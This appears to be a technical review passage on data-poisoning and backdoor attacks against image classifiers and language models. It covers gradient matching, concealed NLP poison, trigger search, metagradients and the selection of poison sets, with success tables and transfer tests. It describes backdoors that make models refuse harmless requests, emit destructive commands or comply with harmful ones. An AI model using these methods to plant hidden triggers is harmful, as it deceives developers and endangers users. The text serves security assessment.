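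Compared with the influence formula, gradient matching leaves out the inverse Hessian, which *Infusion* approximates. Gradient matching also needs only one trained surrogate and the images the attacker plans to edit, so the attacker doesn't have to know the rest of the training set.

### Why ordinary training then lowers the attacker's loss

Suppose the model has two parameters and the attacker's loss has the gradient g = (3, 4). Two candidate poisons have the gradients (4, 3) and (4, −3). All three gradients have length 5.

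cosine for (4, 3) = (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96

cosine for (4, −3) = (3·4 − 4·3) / (5·5) = 0

The developer, who knows nothing about g, trains on the poison with step size 0.01 and so subtracts 0.01 times its gradient from the parameters. To first order, the attacker's loss changes by −0.01 times the dot product:

after a step on (4, 3): −0.01 × 24 = −0.24

after a step on (4, −3): −0.01 × 0 = 0

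A step on the mislabelled otter would change it by −0.01 × 25 = −0.25. The first poison produces 96% of that change even though its label is correct, while the second produces none, although its gradient is just as long.

Curvature adds a small correction. If the attacker's loss curves upwards with strength 1 in every direction, each step also adds ½ × 0.01² × 25, or 0.00125, to that loss. This barely affects the first poison, but at a step size of 1.92 the correction would cancel the whole benefit. Geiping and colleagues prove more generally that a training step lowers the attacker's loss if the step size is small enough compared with the cosine times |g|, divided by the length of the training gradient. (Their statement of the condition inverts this ratio, but the proof has it right.) If the cosine also stays above some positive value for the rest of training, g eventually shrinks to zero.

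This does not guarantee that the attacker's loss ends up low, because the loss can stop changing, with a gradient of zero, while it is still high. The cosine in the proof also involves the gradient of the whole training set, most of which the attacker has not changed. If the poison makes up 1% of the data and has the average gradient (4, 3), it contributes 0.01 × 24 = 0.24 to the dot product with g. The clean examples will outweigh it if their average gradient has a dot product with g below about −0.24. They probably have less effect late in training, because the model already fits most of them and their gradients are small.

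The attacker also matches the gradients at a single set of parameters, while the developer's model passes through thousands of others, so the match may not carry over. Geiping and colleagues tracked the cosine while training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. On clean data, the cosine was positive early on and then turned negative, so normal training worked against the attacker. On poisoned data, it stayed positive throughout.

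### Results on photographs

Geiping and colleagues gave the attacker the architecture of the model under attack, but not its starting parameters, the order of its training data or the random changes made to its images during training. For each case, they picked a target photograph and a wanted class at random and made a new set of poisoned images. They counted an attack as successful only if the model assigned the photograph to the wanted class. The perturbation limit in the table is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

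| Test, all on ResNet-18 | Poison fraction | Perturbation limit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 cases with 8 models each | 1% | 16 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, independent benchmark of 100 cases | 1% | 8 | 45% |
| ImageNet, 10 cases with 1 model each | 0.05% | 8 | 80% |

On the independent benchmark, four earlier attacks scored 0% against the same network. In the first test, feature collision succeeded 1% of the time when Geiping and colleagues ran it in their own framework, while MetaPoison succeeded 43% of the time. Feature collision did much better on a network with only six layers, succeeding 53% of the time, compared with 86% for gradient matching. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to MetaPoison, which was tuned for smaller pixel changes combined with a colour shift.

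The ImageNet result attracted attention because no earlier attack of this type had worked on a dataset that large, with more than a million photographs. The attacker used a pretrained model from the web and needed less than four hours on a graphics processor, whereas Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would have taken over 500 days. But the 80% success rate is based on only ten attempts, eight of which succeeded, and is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 94%.

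The poison fraction also makes the ImageNet attack look smaller than it was, because all the poisoned images come from the class the attacker wants the model to choose. ImageNet has 1,000 classes averaging about 1,280 images each, so 0.05% of the dataset is roughly half a class, and the 0.1% that Geiping and colleagues used in other tests is about a whole class. On CIFAR-10, 1% of the data is a tenth of a class. To judge whether an outsider could carry out such an attack, it helps to know what share of a single class they could supply. A class that depends on one contributor is far more exposed than the overall fraction suggests.

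Data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly flipping, shifting and cropping images during training, also affects whether the attack succeeds. With a perturbation limit of 16 and 1% poison, the attack succeeded every time against models trained without augmentation and 33% of the time against models trained with it. When Geiping and colleagues applied similar random changes while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91%. Augmentation therefore protects only against an attacker who has not planned for it. An outlier filter the researchers tried on the same kind of poison did little better than guessing.

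Each poisoned dataset in these tests changed the model's answer for one photograph. That might be enough for someone who wants a particular suitcase to pass a scanner, an example Geiping and colleagues give, but it is much narrower than a backdoor that works on any input.

### Words instead of pixels

Words can't change by small amounts, but language models convert each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and an attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers. A small step along the gradient usually leads to a point that matches no token. The attacker has to switch to a different token instead, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of such a large change. Choosing tokens this way also ignores grammar, so the resulting text often reads badly.

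Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, dealt with this by combining gradients with trial and error. Their attacker wants a model to misjudge any text that contains a chosen phrase, such as the title of a film. Ordinary users will write the phrase themselves, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the model's inputs. The simplest poison is a set of negative reviews that name the film and are labelled "positive", but a developer could find those by searching for the title. Wallace and colleagues therefore replaced tokens in the reviews one at a time until none of the title remained.

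To choose each replacement, they simulated one training step, as MetaPoison does, and computed the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the token's embedding. They ranked every token in the vocabulary by the dot product of its embedding with this gradient, then tried the most promising ones and kept the one that lowered the loss most. Averaging over several surrogate models made the poison less dependent on any one set of parameters. All the tests used newly trained models.

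| Wanted behaviour | Poison count | Training examples | Poison fraction | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews of one film classed as positive | 50 | 67,439 | 0.07% | 49% |
| Negative text about one phone | 150 | about 50,000 | 0.3% | nearly 20% |
| One drink mistranslated as another | 150 | 160,239 | 0.09% | over 40% |

Explicit poison worked better than concealed poison. Fifty reviews that named the film succeeded every time, and so did just over 30 explicit examples in the translation task. For translation, Wallace and colleagues also had to let the concealed poison keep one word of the phrase. Concealing the poison cut the attack's success by at least half in two of the three tasks.

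The poison fraction for reviews needs the same caution as ImageNet's, because most of the 67,439 training examples are fragments of other examples. Only 6,970 are whole sentences, and the 50 poisons equal about 0.7% of that number. The poisons were also not fully concealed, since many were not fluent English.

### Gradients that choose the trigger

Qiang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Poison Large Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used gradients to search for a trigger, a token or two that would push the model towards a fixed answer when added to the end of a query. They then added this trigger to 40 randomly chosen fine-tuning examples, about 1% of the set. The method is not gradient matching, because it does not optimise the training examples. Each poisoned text stayed readable apart from its last word.

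The search ranks replacement tokens by gradient and tests some of them in full, much as Wallace and colleagues did. It tends to pick tokens that influence the model even before poisoning, so some of the final effect may come from the token rather than the training data.

Qiang and colleagues report that their attack caused the largest drops in accuracy, but their results are more mixed. The figures below compare this attack with one that used a fixed rare token, chosen without gradients. They show how often each poisoned model still recognised a negative film review when the trigger was present.

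| Model | No poison | Fixed rare token | Trigger chosen by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7 billion parameters | 96.5% | 3.1% | 16.1% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | 96.1% | 17.3% | 2.9% |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 94.5% | 97.6% | 8.0% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 96.1% | 96.1% | 7.5% |

On Flan-T5, the attack succeeded only when it used the gradient. On the smaller LLaMA2 model, the fixed token worked better, so an attacker without access to gradients would have been at no disadvantage.

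### A secret in the pretraining data

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) brought full gradient matching to the pretraining of language models. Its method is meant to protect dataset owners by helping them find out whether a company has trained a model on their data. The owner poisons the data before releasing it and later checks the model for the effect.

The owner invents a secret prompt of random tokens and a secret response of one or more random tokens, neither of which appears in the data. The owner then writes passages whose training gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for learning to give that response to that prompt. To find these passages, the owner searches using weighted mixtures of tokens, as *Infusion* does.

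Bouaziz and colleagues scattered these passages through the training data and trained new models from different starting parameters. In one test, they trained a 360-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, of which 0.003% were poison. That is about 150,000 tokens, or roughly 290 passages, counting each repeat.

To check the model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the 20 tokens that the model rates most likely to come next. A model that never saw the poison has 20 chances in 49,136, the size of the vocabulary, of including a randomly drawn response token. If four separate secrets with one-token responses all pass, the probability of this happening by luck is

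(20 / 49,136)⁴ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴

Bouaziz and colleagues reported values of about this size for the 360-million-parameter model. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model with five-token responses, the probability was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly.

These tiny probabilities measure how certain the owner can be, not how strong the attack is. A longer secret gives a smaller probability because more small numbers are multiplied together, even if the model has learned each token no better. A response token passes if it ranks among the top 20, whereas an attacker who wants a model to write it would usually need it to rank first. *Winter Soldier* does show, more clearly than Rosser and colleagues' experiments on stories had, that pretraining on a very small fraction of optimised text can teach a model an association that appears nowhere in its data.

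Inserting the secret directly remained the most effective method. The advantage of the indirect version is that a company cannot remove the secret by blocking text copied from the training data. But the passages are jumbles of words, and an ordinary quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Routine data cleaning might therefore delete them even if the developer doesn't suspect poisoning.

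The owner must also have the company's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, and enough computing power to train a language model as the surrogate. A larger surrogate helped. Against a target with 135 million parameters, poison made on a surrogate of the same size gave a probability of about 10⁻³, while poison made on the 1.4-billion-parameter model gave about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

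All these shortcuts replace the training run with something simpler. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) works on the exact problem instead, using metagradients. A metagradient shows how a measure of the finished model would respond to a small change in the training set-up, including the value of any pixel in the training data.

Computing it means working backwards from the finished model. Each training step depends on the parameters left by the step before, so the calculation goes back through every step to the first, adding the direct effect of the data used at each one. It therefore needs the model's states from every step in reverse order, and storing them all takes too much memory for a large model.

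Engstrom and colleagues store only a few states and recreate the others by rerunning parts of the training, with all its random choices fixed so that each repeat is identical. For a run of 1,024 steps, one version of the method keeps about 20 states in memory and takes about 11 times as many training steps as a single run. Another keeps 64 states and takes about three times as many steps. Both versions find the exact direction for every pixel in one calculation, whereas testing the pixels separately would take a run for each.

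Exact metagradients were useless for ordinary training procedures, because a tiny change in the data could alter the finished model so abruptly that the metagradient was often infinite. Engstrom and colleagues had to modify the network, for example by scaling down its final output, until the finished model responded smoothly to changes in the data. These modifications reduced accuracy only slightly.

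They then used metagradients for the oldest aim of data poisoning, lowering a model's general accuracy. Their attacker could replace 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images (2.5%), changing both pixels and labels. The only limit on an image was that its pixel values had to remain valid, so this is not clean-label poisoning. For each measurement, they trained a new model from new starting parameters on a reshuffled dataset.

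| Training | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed procedure used to make the poison | 92% | 78% |
| Standard procedure | 92.8% | 82.6% |

Corrupting 2.5% of the data lowered the network's accuracy by 14 percentage points, to below the 83% that a single-layer network achieves on clean data. The best previous attack lowered accuracy by less than one point under the same limits. Researchers had previously struggled to lower a deep network's accuracy by more than the percentage of data they corrupted.

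The second row is the fairer estimate of the danger, since an attacker cannot make the developer use a smoothed training procedure. About a quarter of the damage disappeared when the training procedure changed. The method also works for any measure that varies smoothly with the parameters, including the attacker's loss on a single photograph. Engstrom and colleagues have computed metagradients for language models with 2 billion parameters, though they used them to choose better training data.

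## Testing whether gradient guidance beats random selection

Most of the comparisons so far have been with unpoisoned models, explicit poison or rival attacks. None of these shows whether the gradient calculation itself made an attack stronger. To test that, researchers have to compare the attack with an equal number of randomly chosen poisoned examples, because even carelessly chosen poison may sometimes work.

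### Counting the trial runs

Gradient guidance and random selection also need the same number of trial runs. Fine-tuning a model on each of ten poison sets and keeping the best gives an advantage over trying only one set, even if the method used to choose them is no better than random selection.

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) show in *Pick Your Poison* how large this advantage can be. In one experiment, they poisoned a language model that shops on a simulated website so that it would buy a particular expensive item whenever a customer asked for that type of product. Across 750 random sets of two poison examples each, the average success rate was 8.5% and the median was zero, but the top 5% of sets succeeded at least 66% of the time.

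The chance that ten random sets include at least one from that top 5% is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An uninformative selection method given ten trials would therefore reach 66% in about four out of ten studies. That result would look like a major improvement over the 8.5% average for single random sets.

### Same count, different examples

For their main experiments, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, with three backdoors. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger was meant to make the model refuse a harmless request, answer with a destructive computer command, or agree to a harmful request. Each poisoned example explicitly paired a prompt containing the trigger with the response the attacker wanted. The attacker only had to choose which prompts to use from a pool of 800 or 900.

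With everything else fixed, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on that choice. The researchers used the whole training set at every step instead of random batches, so the result for a given set is repeatable and random variation during training does not explain the range.

The full range is probably wider. In a smaller version of the refusal test, 82% of random sets never produced the behaviour, while the best set reported from the researchers' own search method succeeded 78% of the time. But Muhamed and colleagues deliberately used the smallest number of poisoned examples that had a noticeable effect, and the choice of examples should matter most when there are so few. An attacker who can insert many more examples would presumably gain less from choosing them carefully.

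The small benchmark used two to five poisoned examples with 100 or 200 clean ones, a poison fraction of about 2% to 5%. The full benchmark used five or nine poisoned examples with roughly 900 to 1,000 clean ones, a poison fraction of about 0.5% to 1%.

### Three gradient scores

Let r be the average gradient of the loss for giving the wanted response to a sample of prompts that contain the trigger. Let g be the gradient for one candidate poisoned example, computed at the same parameters. As in gradient matching, the attacker wants g to point the same way as r. Three ways to measure this are

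dot product = r · g

cosine = (r · g) / (|r| |g|)

TRAK = rᵀ F⁻¹ g

Unlike the cosine, the dot product favours examples with large gradients. TRAK (Park et al., 2023) also takes account of the clean data. It divides by F, a matrix built from the clean examples' gradients, which plays the same role as the Hessian in the influence formula. An example then gets less credit for moving the parameters in directions where the clean examples have large gradients.

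The scores can disagree even in a model with two parameters. Suppose r is (1, 1), F is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, and two candidates have the gradients (4, 0) and (1, 1).

| Candidate's gradient | Dot product | Cosine | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

An attacker who used the dot product would pick the first candidate, and one who used either of the others would pick the second.

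For a real model, F is too large to compute directly, so TRAK compresses each gradient into a short list of numbers by taking random weighted sums of its entries. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. The original method also averages scores over several models, each trained on a random part of the data, while Muhamed and colleagues' basic version uses a single model.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compares TRAK's scores with the true effect of removing an example and retraining. It finds that both the compression and the assumption that the model's output changes linearly with its parameters can introduce large errors. As a result, TRAK can put examples in the wrong order, but it still separates those with much influence from those with little. The paper's main proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training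 examples, and the models in the fine-tuning experiments here have far more.

### Equal trials, equal averages

On the small benchmark, Muhamed and colleagues ranked possible poison sets by the sum of their examples' scores. They fine-tuned a model on each of the top ten sets and kept the set that did best on prompts not used in the final measurement.

| How the poison set was chosen | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
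|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, average set | 1 | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Cosine | 10 | 25% | 32% | 12% | 23% |
| Dot product | 10 | 19% | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| TRAK | 10 | 37% | 57% | 0% | 31% |
| TRAK plus similarity | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% | 40% |
| TRAK plus similarity | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
| At random, best set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Learned scorer | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

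The best gradient-based method averaged 40%, compared with 24% for random sets, but it was the best of more than a dozen variants. Besides gradients, its score used the similarity between the model's internal representations of each candidate and of the targeted prompts.

A fairer comparison would give random selection ten trials too. In the refusal test, 18% of random sets worked at all. The average success rate across all random sets was 4%, so the sets that worked succeeded about 22% of the time. Ten random sets have an 86% chance of including at least one that works, so the best of ten should average at least 19%. Using that figure for the refusal test alone would raise random selection's average across all three tests from 24% to about 29%.

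Muhamed and colleagues ran the fairer comparison on the full benchmark. With ten trials each, random selection averaged 34% and the best single gradient-based ranking averaged 38%. They also tested two versions of a method that builds sets one example at a time from TRAK scores. Taking the better version in each test gave an average of 49%, but an attacker would have needed more trials to find out which version was better.

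With 1,500 trials each on the small benchmark, random selection and the best gradient-based method both averaged 56%. The gradient-based method was 19 points ahead on refusal but 8 points behind on the command and 11 behind on compliance. On SmolLM, a much smaller model with 360 million parameters, TRAK reached 54% after 1,500 trials, while random search levelled off at about 45%. Gradient scores seem to contain useful information, but an attacker could not count on them to beat random search.

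The learned scorer is a small text model that Muhamed and colleagues trained on the results of earlier trial runs to predict how well a whole poison set would work. It ranks many untested sets, and the researchers fine-tune on a few of the highest-ranked ones to estimate how bad the worst case might be.

Its 77% average is slightly inflated because the researchers report the best configuration for each test. Either of their two main search strategies, used throughout, would have averaged about 72% or 73%. Even so, the result is only a minimum for the worst case, because nobody knows how well the most effective of the roughly 27 billion ways to choose four examples from 900 would work.

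The scorer uses only the text of the examples, so it doesn't need the target's gradients. Muhamed and colleagues used it on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a commercial fine-tuning service that did not reveal the weights. Using 200 trials, with two poisoned examples out of 202, they reached a success rate of 72%, compared with 46% for the best random set and 16% for an average one. Keeping weights secret therefore doesn't prevent this kind of search if outsiders can fine-tune the model and measure the result.

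### Why good examples can make a poor set

Ranking sets by the sum of their scores assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the set. Muhamed and colleagues write the strength of a set more generally as

strength = constant + sum of individual effects + sum of pair effects + …

A pair effect is negative when two examples are redundant and together add less than the sum of their separate effects, and positive when they are complementary and add more. Adding up individual scores leaves out these effects.

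The error can matter even if every individual score is exact. Suppose two examples have an effect of 1 each and no pair effect, while two others have an effect of 0.9 each and a pair effect of 1. An attacker who picks the two examples with the highest individual scores gets a total effect of 2, while the other pair would have given 0.9 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.8.

The refusal test shows how much this matters in practice. Muhamed and colleagues first measured every candidate on its own by fine-tuning on it, so these results involved no gradient estimates. They then compared three sets of four:

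- Four copies of the best single example had a success rate of 0%.
- The four best single examples together reached 49%.
- A set built one example at a time, always adding whichever helped most, reached 76%.

The third set had a success rate of 0% with two examples and 33% with three. Muhamed and colleagues treat such jumps as evidence that the examples interact. But a jump could also occur without interaction, because the test counts a success only when the wanted response becomes the model's most likely answer. Each example might raise that response's probability by a similar amount, with only the last few pushing it past the threshold. The result with four copies of the best example is stronger evidence of interaction, because if effects only added up, repeating that example would give the strongest possible set, wherever the threshold lay.

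Penalising similar examples can reduce redundancy. In one series of experiments, sets chosen purely for high TRAK scores succeeded 3% to 6% of the time on the full refusal test. Adding a penalty for similarity and tuning its strength raised the best result to 76%, close to the learned scorer's 80%. On the command test, the same approach reached 49%, compared with 69% for the learned scorer. Sets selected only for dissimilarity, ignoring TRAK scores, did worse on the refusal test than sets chosen purely for their scores.

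TRAK's scores for individual examples were also inaccurate. Muhamed and colleagues compared them with the results of fine-tuning on each candidate separately, and the rank correlation was 0.52 for refusal, 0.23 for the command and −0.17 for compliance. Of the 100 examples that TRAK ranked highest for compliance, 3 were among the 100 that worked best, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected by chance. Better influence estimates could correct these errors but would not account for interactions between examples.

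### When a higher score means a weaker attack

When Muhamed and colleagues expanded the pool from 900 examples to 50,000 in a test on SmolLM, the sets chosen by TRAK had higher scores, but the success rate of the best of the top ten fell from 36% to 16%. A larger pool should help an attacker, because it adds new candidates and keeps all the old ones. Random search did about equally well in both pools, and the learned scorer improved from 60% to 68%, so the larger pool itself was not worse.

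This is overfitting to the score. A candidate can rank highly because it is effective or because TRAK overestimates its effect. With 50,000 candidates, there are many more chances for a large overestimate to reach the top of the ranking. The highest-ranked examples may also be redundant because they resemble one another. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

Muhamed and colleagues saw a similar problem when they rewrote poisoned examples word by word to raise their TRAK scores. The scores roughly doubled in all three tests. The attack's success rate rose from 38% to 69% in the refusal test but stayed between 9% and 13% in the other two, so a higher score did not reliably mean a stronger attack.

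The learned scorer can fail in the same way. When the researchers searched too aggressively for sets it rated highly, the predicted strength improved, but actual success sometimes fell below 10%. They therefore used its predictions only to shortlist sets and made the final choice using fine-tuning runs.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Influence scores might still help identify examples worth changing. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this on four open models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, using abstention (declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer) as the target behaviour. The researchers used EK-FAC to estimate how each of 64,000 fine-tuning examples affected abstention, then selected 1,600 examples (2.5%) from each end of the ranking.

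They retrained each model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts but replacing the responses. For comparison, they made the same changes to randomly chosen examples. They kept the order of the training data fixed.

Deleting the selected examples or giving them extra weight did not reliably beat making the same change to random examples, even though influence functions are supposed to predict the effects of these changes. Some models moved in the opposite direction from the prediction. Using more extreme weights or selecting more examples did not produce a consistent pattern.

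Replacing the responses had much larger effects. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers replaced 1,600 responses with refusals. The influence scores predicted that giving more weight to "helpful" examples would strengthen abstention, and that giving more weight to "harmful" examples would weaken it.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
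|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1 billion parameters | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3, 4 billion | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2, 7 billion | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Influence-based selection beat random selection in all eight comparisons, though only narrowly for the harmful examples in Gemma3. In a separate test on the smallest model, selecting by EK-FAC influence produced larger lasting effects than TRAK, simple gradient products and the other methods tested.

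These scores were therefore poor at predicting the effect of giving an example more or less weight, but fairly good at identifying where a new response would have the most effect. Many of the selected examples contained unanswerable questions, even when the original response did not abstain. Rewriting those responses teaches the model how to handle similar prompts.

Influence scores may have helped more here than in Muhamed and colleagues' experiments because a general fine-tuning set contains many examples unrelated to abstention, which the scores could help exclude. In Muhamed and colleagues' pools, every candidate already contained the trigger and the wanted response, so there were fewer differences for a score to detect. They also selected only two to nine examples, so a few bad choices could ruin a set, whereas errors among 1,600 examples could partly cancel out.

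Rewriting randomly chosen examples can also do a lot of damage. In a further test, the researchers replaced 1,600 responses with statements of compliance to weaken the larger OLMo2 model's refusal of harmful requests. Its score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, fell from 84% to 63% with random examples and to 42% with examples selected by influence, twice as large a drop. On the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, another safety benchmark, the score fell from 79% to 35% with random examples and to 33% with selected ones, so selection made little difference.

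### What an assessor should run

An assessor who tests a fine-tuning process with one random poison set could easily miss a serious weakness. In the small refusal test, a single random set had an 82% chance of showing no effect, and three sets had a 55% chance of all showing no effect. Averaging many random sets can also understate the worst case. In one test the average was 4%, while a better choice of examples reached 78%.

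Influence scores do not solve this problem. A high score is a reason to test an example, but it does not show that the example is dangerous, and the top-scoring sets can look safer than random ones. In the small compliance test, TRAK's top ten sets all had a success rate of 0%, while random sets averaged 28%. An assessor who tested only the highest-scoring sets would have concluded that the attack did not work.

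A useful assessment would test many random sets and some chosen by a search, then report the poison count, the spread of results and the number of trial runs. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a 1,500-run search on one of their small tests takes about 76 hours on a single graphics processor and costs $75 to $150, which many assessors and many attackers could afford.

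## Checking whether the effect reaches other models and survives more training

An attacker who cannot train the target model has to make the poison using a surrogate model. The target model will start from different parameters, and it may also have a different architecture, different training data and a longer training run. Researchers have measured how much these differences weaken the poison's effect, far more thoroughly for photographs than for text.

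### Why poison can carry over

In gradient matching, the attacker edits dog pictures until their gradient on a surrogate network points the same way as the gradient for labeling a particular otter a dog. The poison works on a second network to the extent that the angle between those two gradients is also small there. The angle has to be measured within each network, because a gradient has one entry per parameter and different networks have different parameters.

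The last layer of a classifier shows what this depends on. Let φ(x) be the features that the earlier layers compute for picture x, and let p be the probability of "dog" that the last layer gives it. If the only choice is between "dog" and "not dog", the gradient for the last layer's weights on a picture labelled "dog" is

gradient = (p − 1) φ(x)

Since p is below 1, the first factor is negative for both the edited dog picture and the otter. It affects only the length of each gradient, so the angle between the gradients equals the angle between the features:

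cosine = φ(dog) · φ(otter) / (|φ(dog)| |φ(otter)|)

Suppose the surrogate gives the edited dog picture the features (1, 2) and the otter (2, 1). The cosine between them is 0.8. If a second network gives the same pictures (2, 1) and (−1, 2), the cosine is 0, and a training step on the poison no longer moves that network's last layer closer to calling the otter a dog. Transfer is possible because networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn similar features.

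Geiping and colleagues consider an attacker who can change pixels without restriction. The best poison would then be the otter photograph itself, labeled "dog", and its gradient would match the wanted one in every network throughout training. A tighter limit on the edits moves the poison away from this ideal and makes the match depend more on details of the surrogate, so disguised poison should transfer less well than explicit poison.

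A different architecture computes different features, which weakens the gradient match. For text, a different tokenizer is another obstacle. A gradient-guided search picks replacement tokens by their embeddings in the surrogate, but another tokenizer may split the same word into several pieces with unrelated embeddings. Data order and training length change which parameter values the developer's model passes through, and the attacker has matched gradients at only a few of them.

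### From a fresh copy to another architecture

The smallest difference between the model used to craft the poison and the model trained on it is a new set of starting parameters. Geiping and colleagues tested this case on the benchmark that one of them had helped create, where gradient matching had succeeded 45% of the time. They also tested the same poison on two other architectures. Each figure below covers 100 cases, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned.

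| Surrogates used to make the poison | New ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

The attack's success rate fell by about a fifth when it moved to MobileNet-V2, which Geiping and colleagues describe as similar to ResNet-18, and by more than four fifths when it moved to VGG11. Adding surrogates of the same architecture helped only against that architecture. Including VGG11 among the surrogates raised success on VGG11 to 35%, but in that case the attacker already knows the architecture and only the starting parameters are new. Mixing surrogates lets an attacker cover the architectures a developer might use, but this result does not show that the attack transfers to an architecture the attacker left out.

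The attacker's knowledge of the data seems to matter less. In tests on ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained the target on a random part of the poisoned dataset, discarding both clean and poisoned images. The attack succeeded in all five runs when they discarded half the data and in three of five when they discarded 70%. When the surrogate had also seen only a random part of the data, the attack succeeded in four of five runs with half discarded and three of five with 70% discarded. Five runs are too few to rank these conditions, but an attacker evidently doesn't need the developer's exact dataset.

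Their most realistic test used Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains an image classifier on uploaded data without revealing the model. They poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet using a ResNet-18 surrogate and trained five models through the service. The attackers' intended class was among the top five predictions in every run but came first in only one. The researchers tested only one target photograph, allowed pixel changes four times as large as in their main ImageNet result, and reported no result for an unpoisoned AutoML model. The test shows that poison can affect a model whose architecture the attacker does not know, but one success in five runs is a weak basis for estimating how often the attack works.

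### Infusion between two architectures

Rosser and colleagues tested whether poison transfers between two image classifiers, a small ResNet and a plain convolutional network (CNN), which lacks the ResNet's shortcut connections between layers. They made poison on each network and evaluated it on both, using three photographs for each of the 100 combinations of true class and the class the attacker wanted, or 300 trials. The two networks also used different optimizers (the procedures that turn gradients into parameter updates), so the test did not isolate the effect of architecture.

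Poison made on either network had a weak effect on the other. Poison made on the CNN generally worked better on the ResNet than the reverse, and the effect transferred far better for some pairs of classes than for others. Rosser and colleagues often saw the probability of the target class rise by 20 to 50 percentage points on the other network. In an earlier test, random noise raised it by at most about 10 points.

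These rises overstate the attack's typical effect because the published results for each pair of classes show the best change among three photographs, not the average. A pair can therefore look vulnerable when only one photograph responded. In ten of the 100 combinations, the class the attack aims for is also the photograph's true class. Rosser and colleagues do not report how often the second network predicted the intended class. In the earlier 2,000 trials, even the network used to produce the poison predicted that class only 37% of the time, so the rate after transfer was probably lower.

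A single poisoned dataset could plausibly affect several independently trained models, as the paper's summary suggests, but the measured effect is closer to the paper's description of transfer as occasional.

### Poison sets on nine language models

For language models, Muhamed and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. They fine-tuned nine other models on each of ten poison sets that their learned scorer had selected for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, and on each of ten random sets. The selection did not use gradients, so the experiment tests whether well-chosen explicit poison also works on other models, which is easier to achieve than transferring gradient-guided edits.

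The researchers measured the loss on the wanted response when the trigger was present. A lower loss means a stronger backdoor. The table shows by how much the best selected set beat the best random set for each model. Negative figures mean the random set did better.

| Model fine-tuned on the poison | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
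| LLaMA-3.2, 3 billion | 0.03 | 0.76 | −0.16 |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.03 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.03 | −0.43 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Yi-1.5, 9 billion | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.07 |

The selected sets won on six of nine models for refusal, six for compliance and four for the command. That makes 16 wins in 27 comparisons, and tossing a coin 27 times would give at least 16 heads about 22% of the time. Several wins were also tiny, such as the one for refusal on Gemma-2, where the loss values were 0.590 and 0.591.

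A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the backdoor works. On the smaller LLaMA-2 model, the loss for refusal was about 2.0 with either kind of set, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 13% for each token of the refusal, so neither kind is likely to have made that model refuse reliably. The comparison also uses the best of ten sets, chosen separately for each model. An attacker who couldn't train the target would have to choose one set without knowing which was best.

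A model's similarity to the original did not reliably predict whether the selected sets would beat the random ones. The selected sets won all three tests on LLaMA-3.1, the closest relative, and on Qwen3, which comes from another developer, but lost all three on the smaller LLaMA-2 model and on Yi-1.5. They won six of nine comparisons on the three models that share LLaMA-3's tokenizer and ten of 18 on the other six models, so a different tokenizer made little difference for this readable, explicit poison.

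Muhamed and colleagues report an advantage within the LLaMA family on the command test. The figures above show an average gain of 0.11 within the family and a loss of 0.09 outside it, although the paper's text gives a gain of 0.09 and a loss of 0.03. Either way, the advantage depends on one model, the 3-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2. On the rest of the family, the selected sets did slightly worse than random ones.

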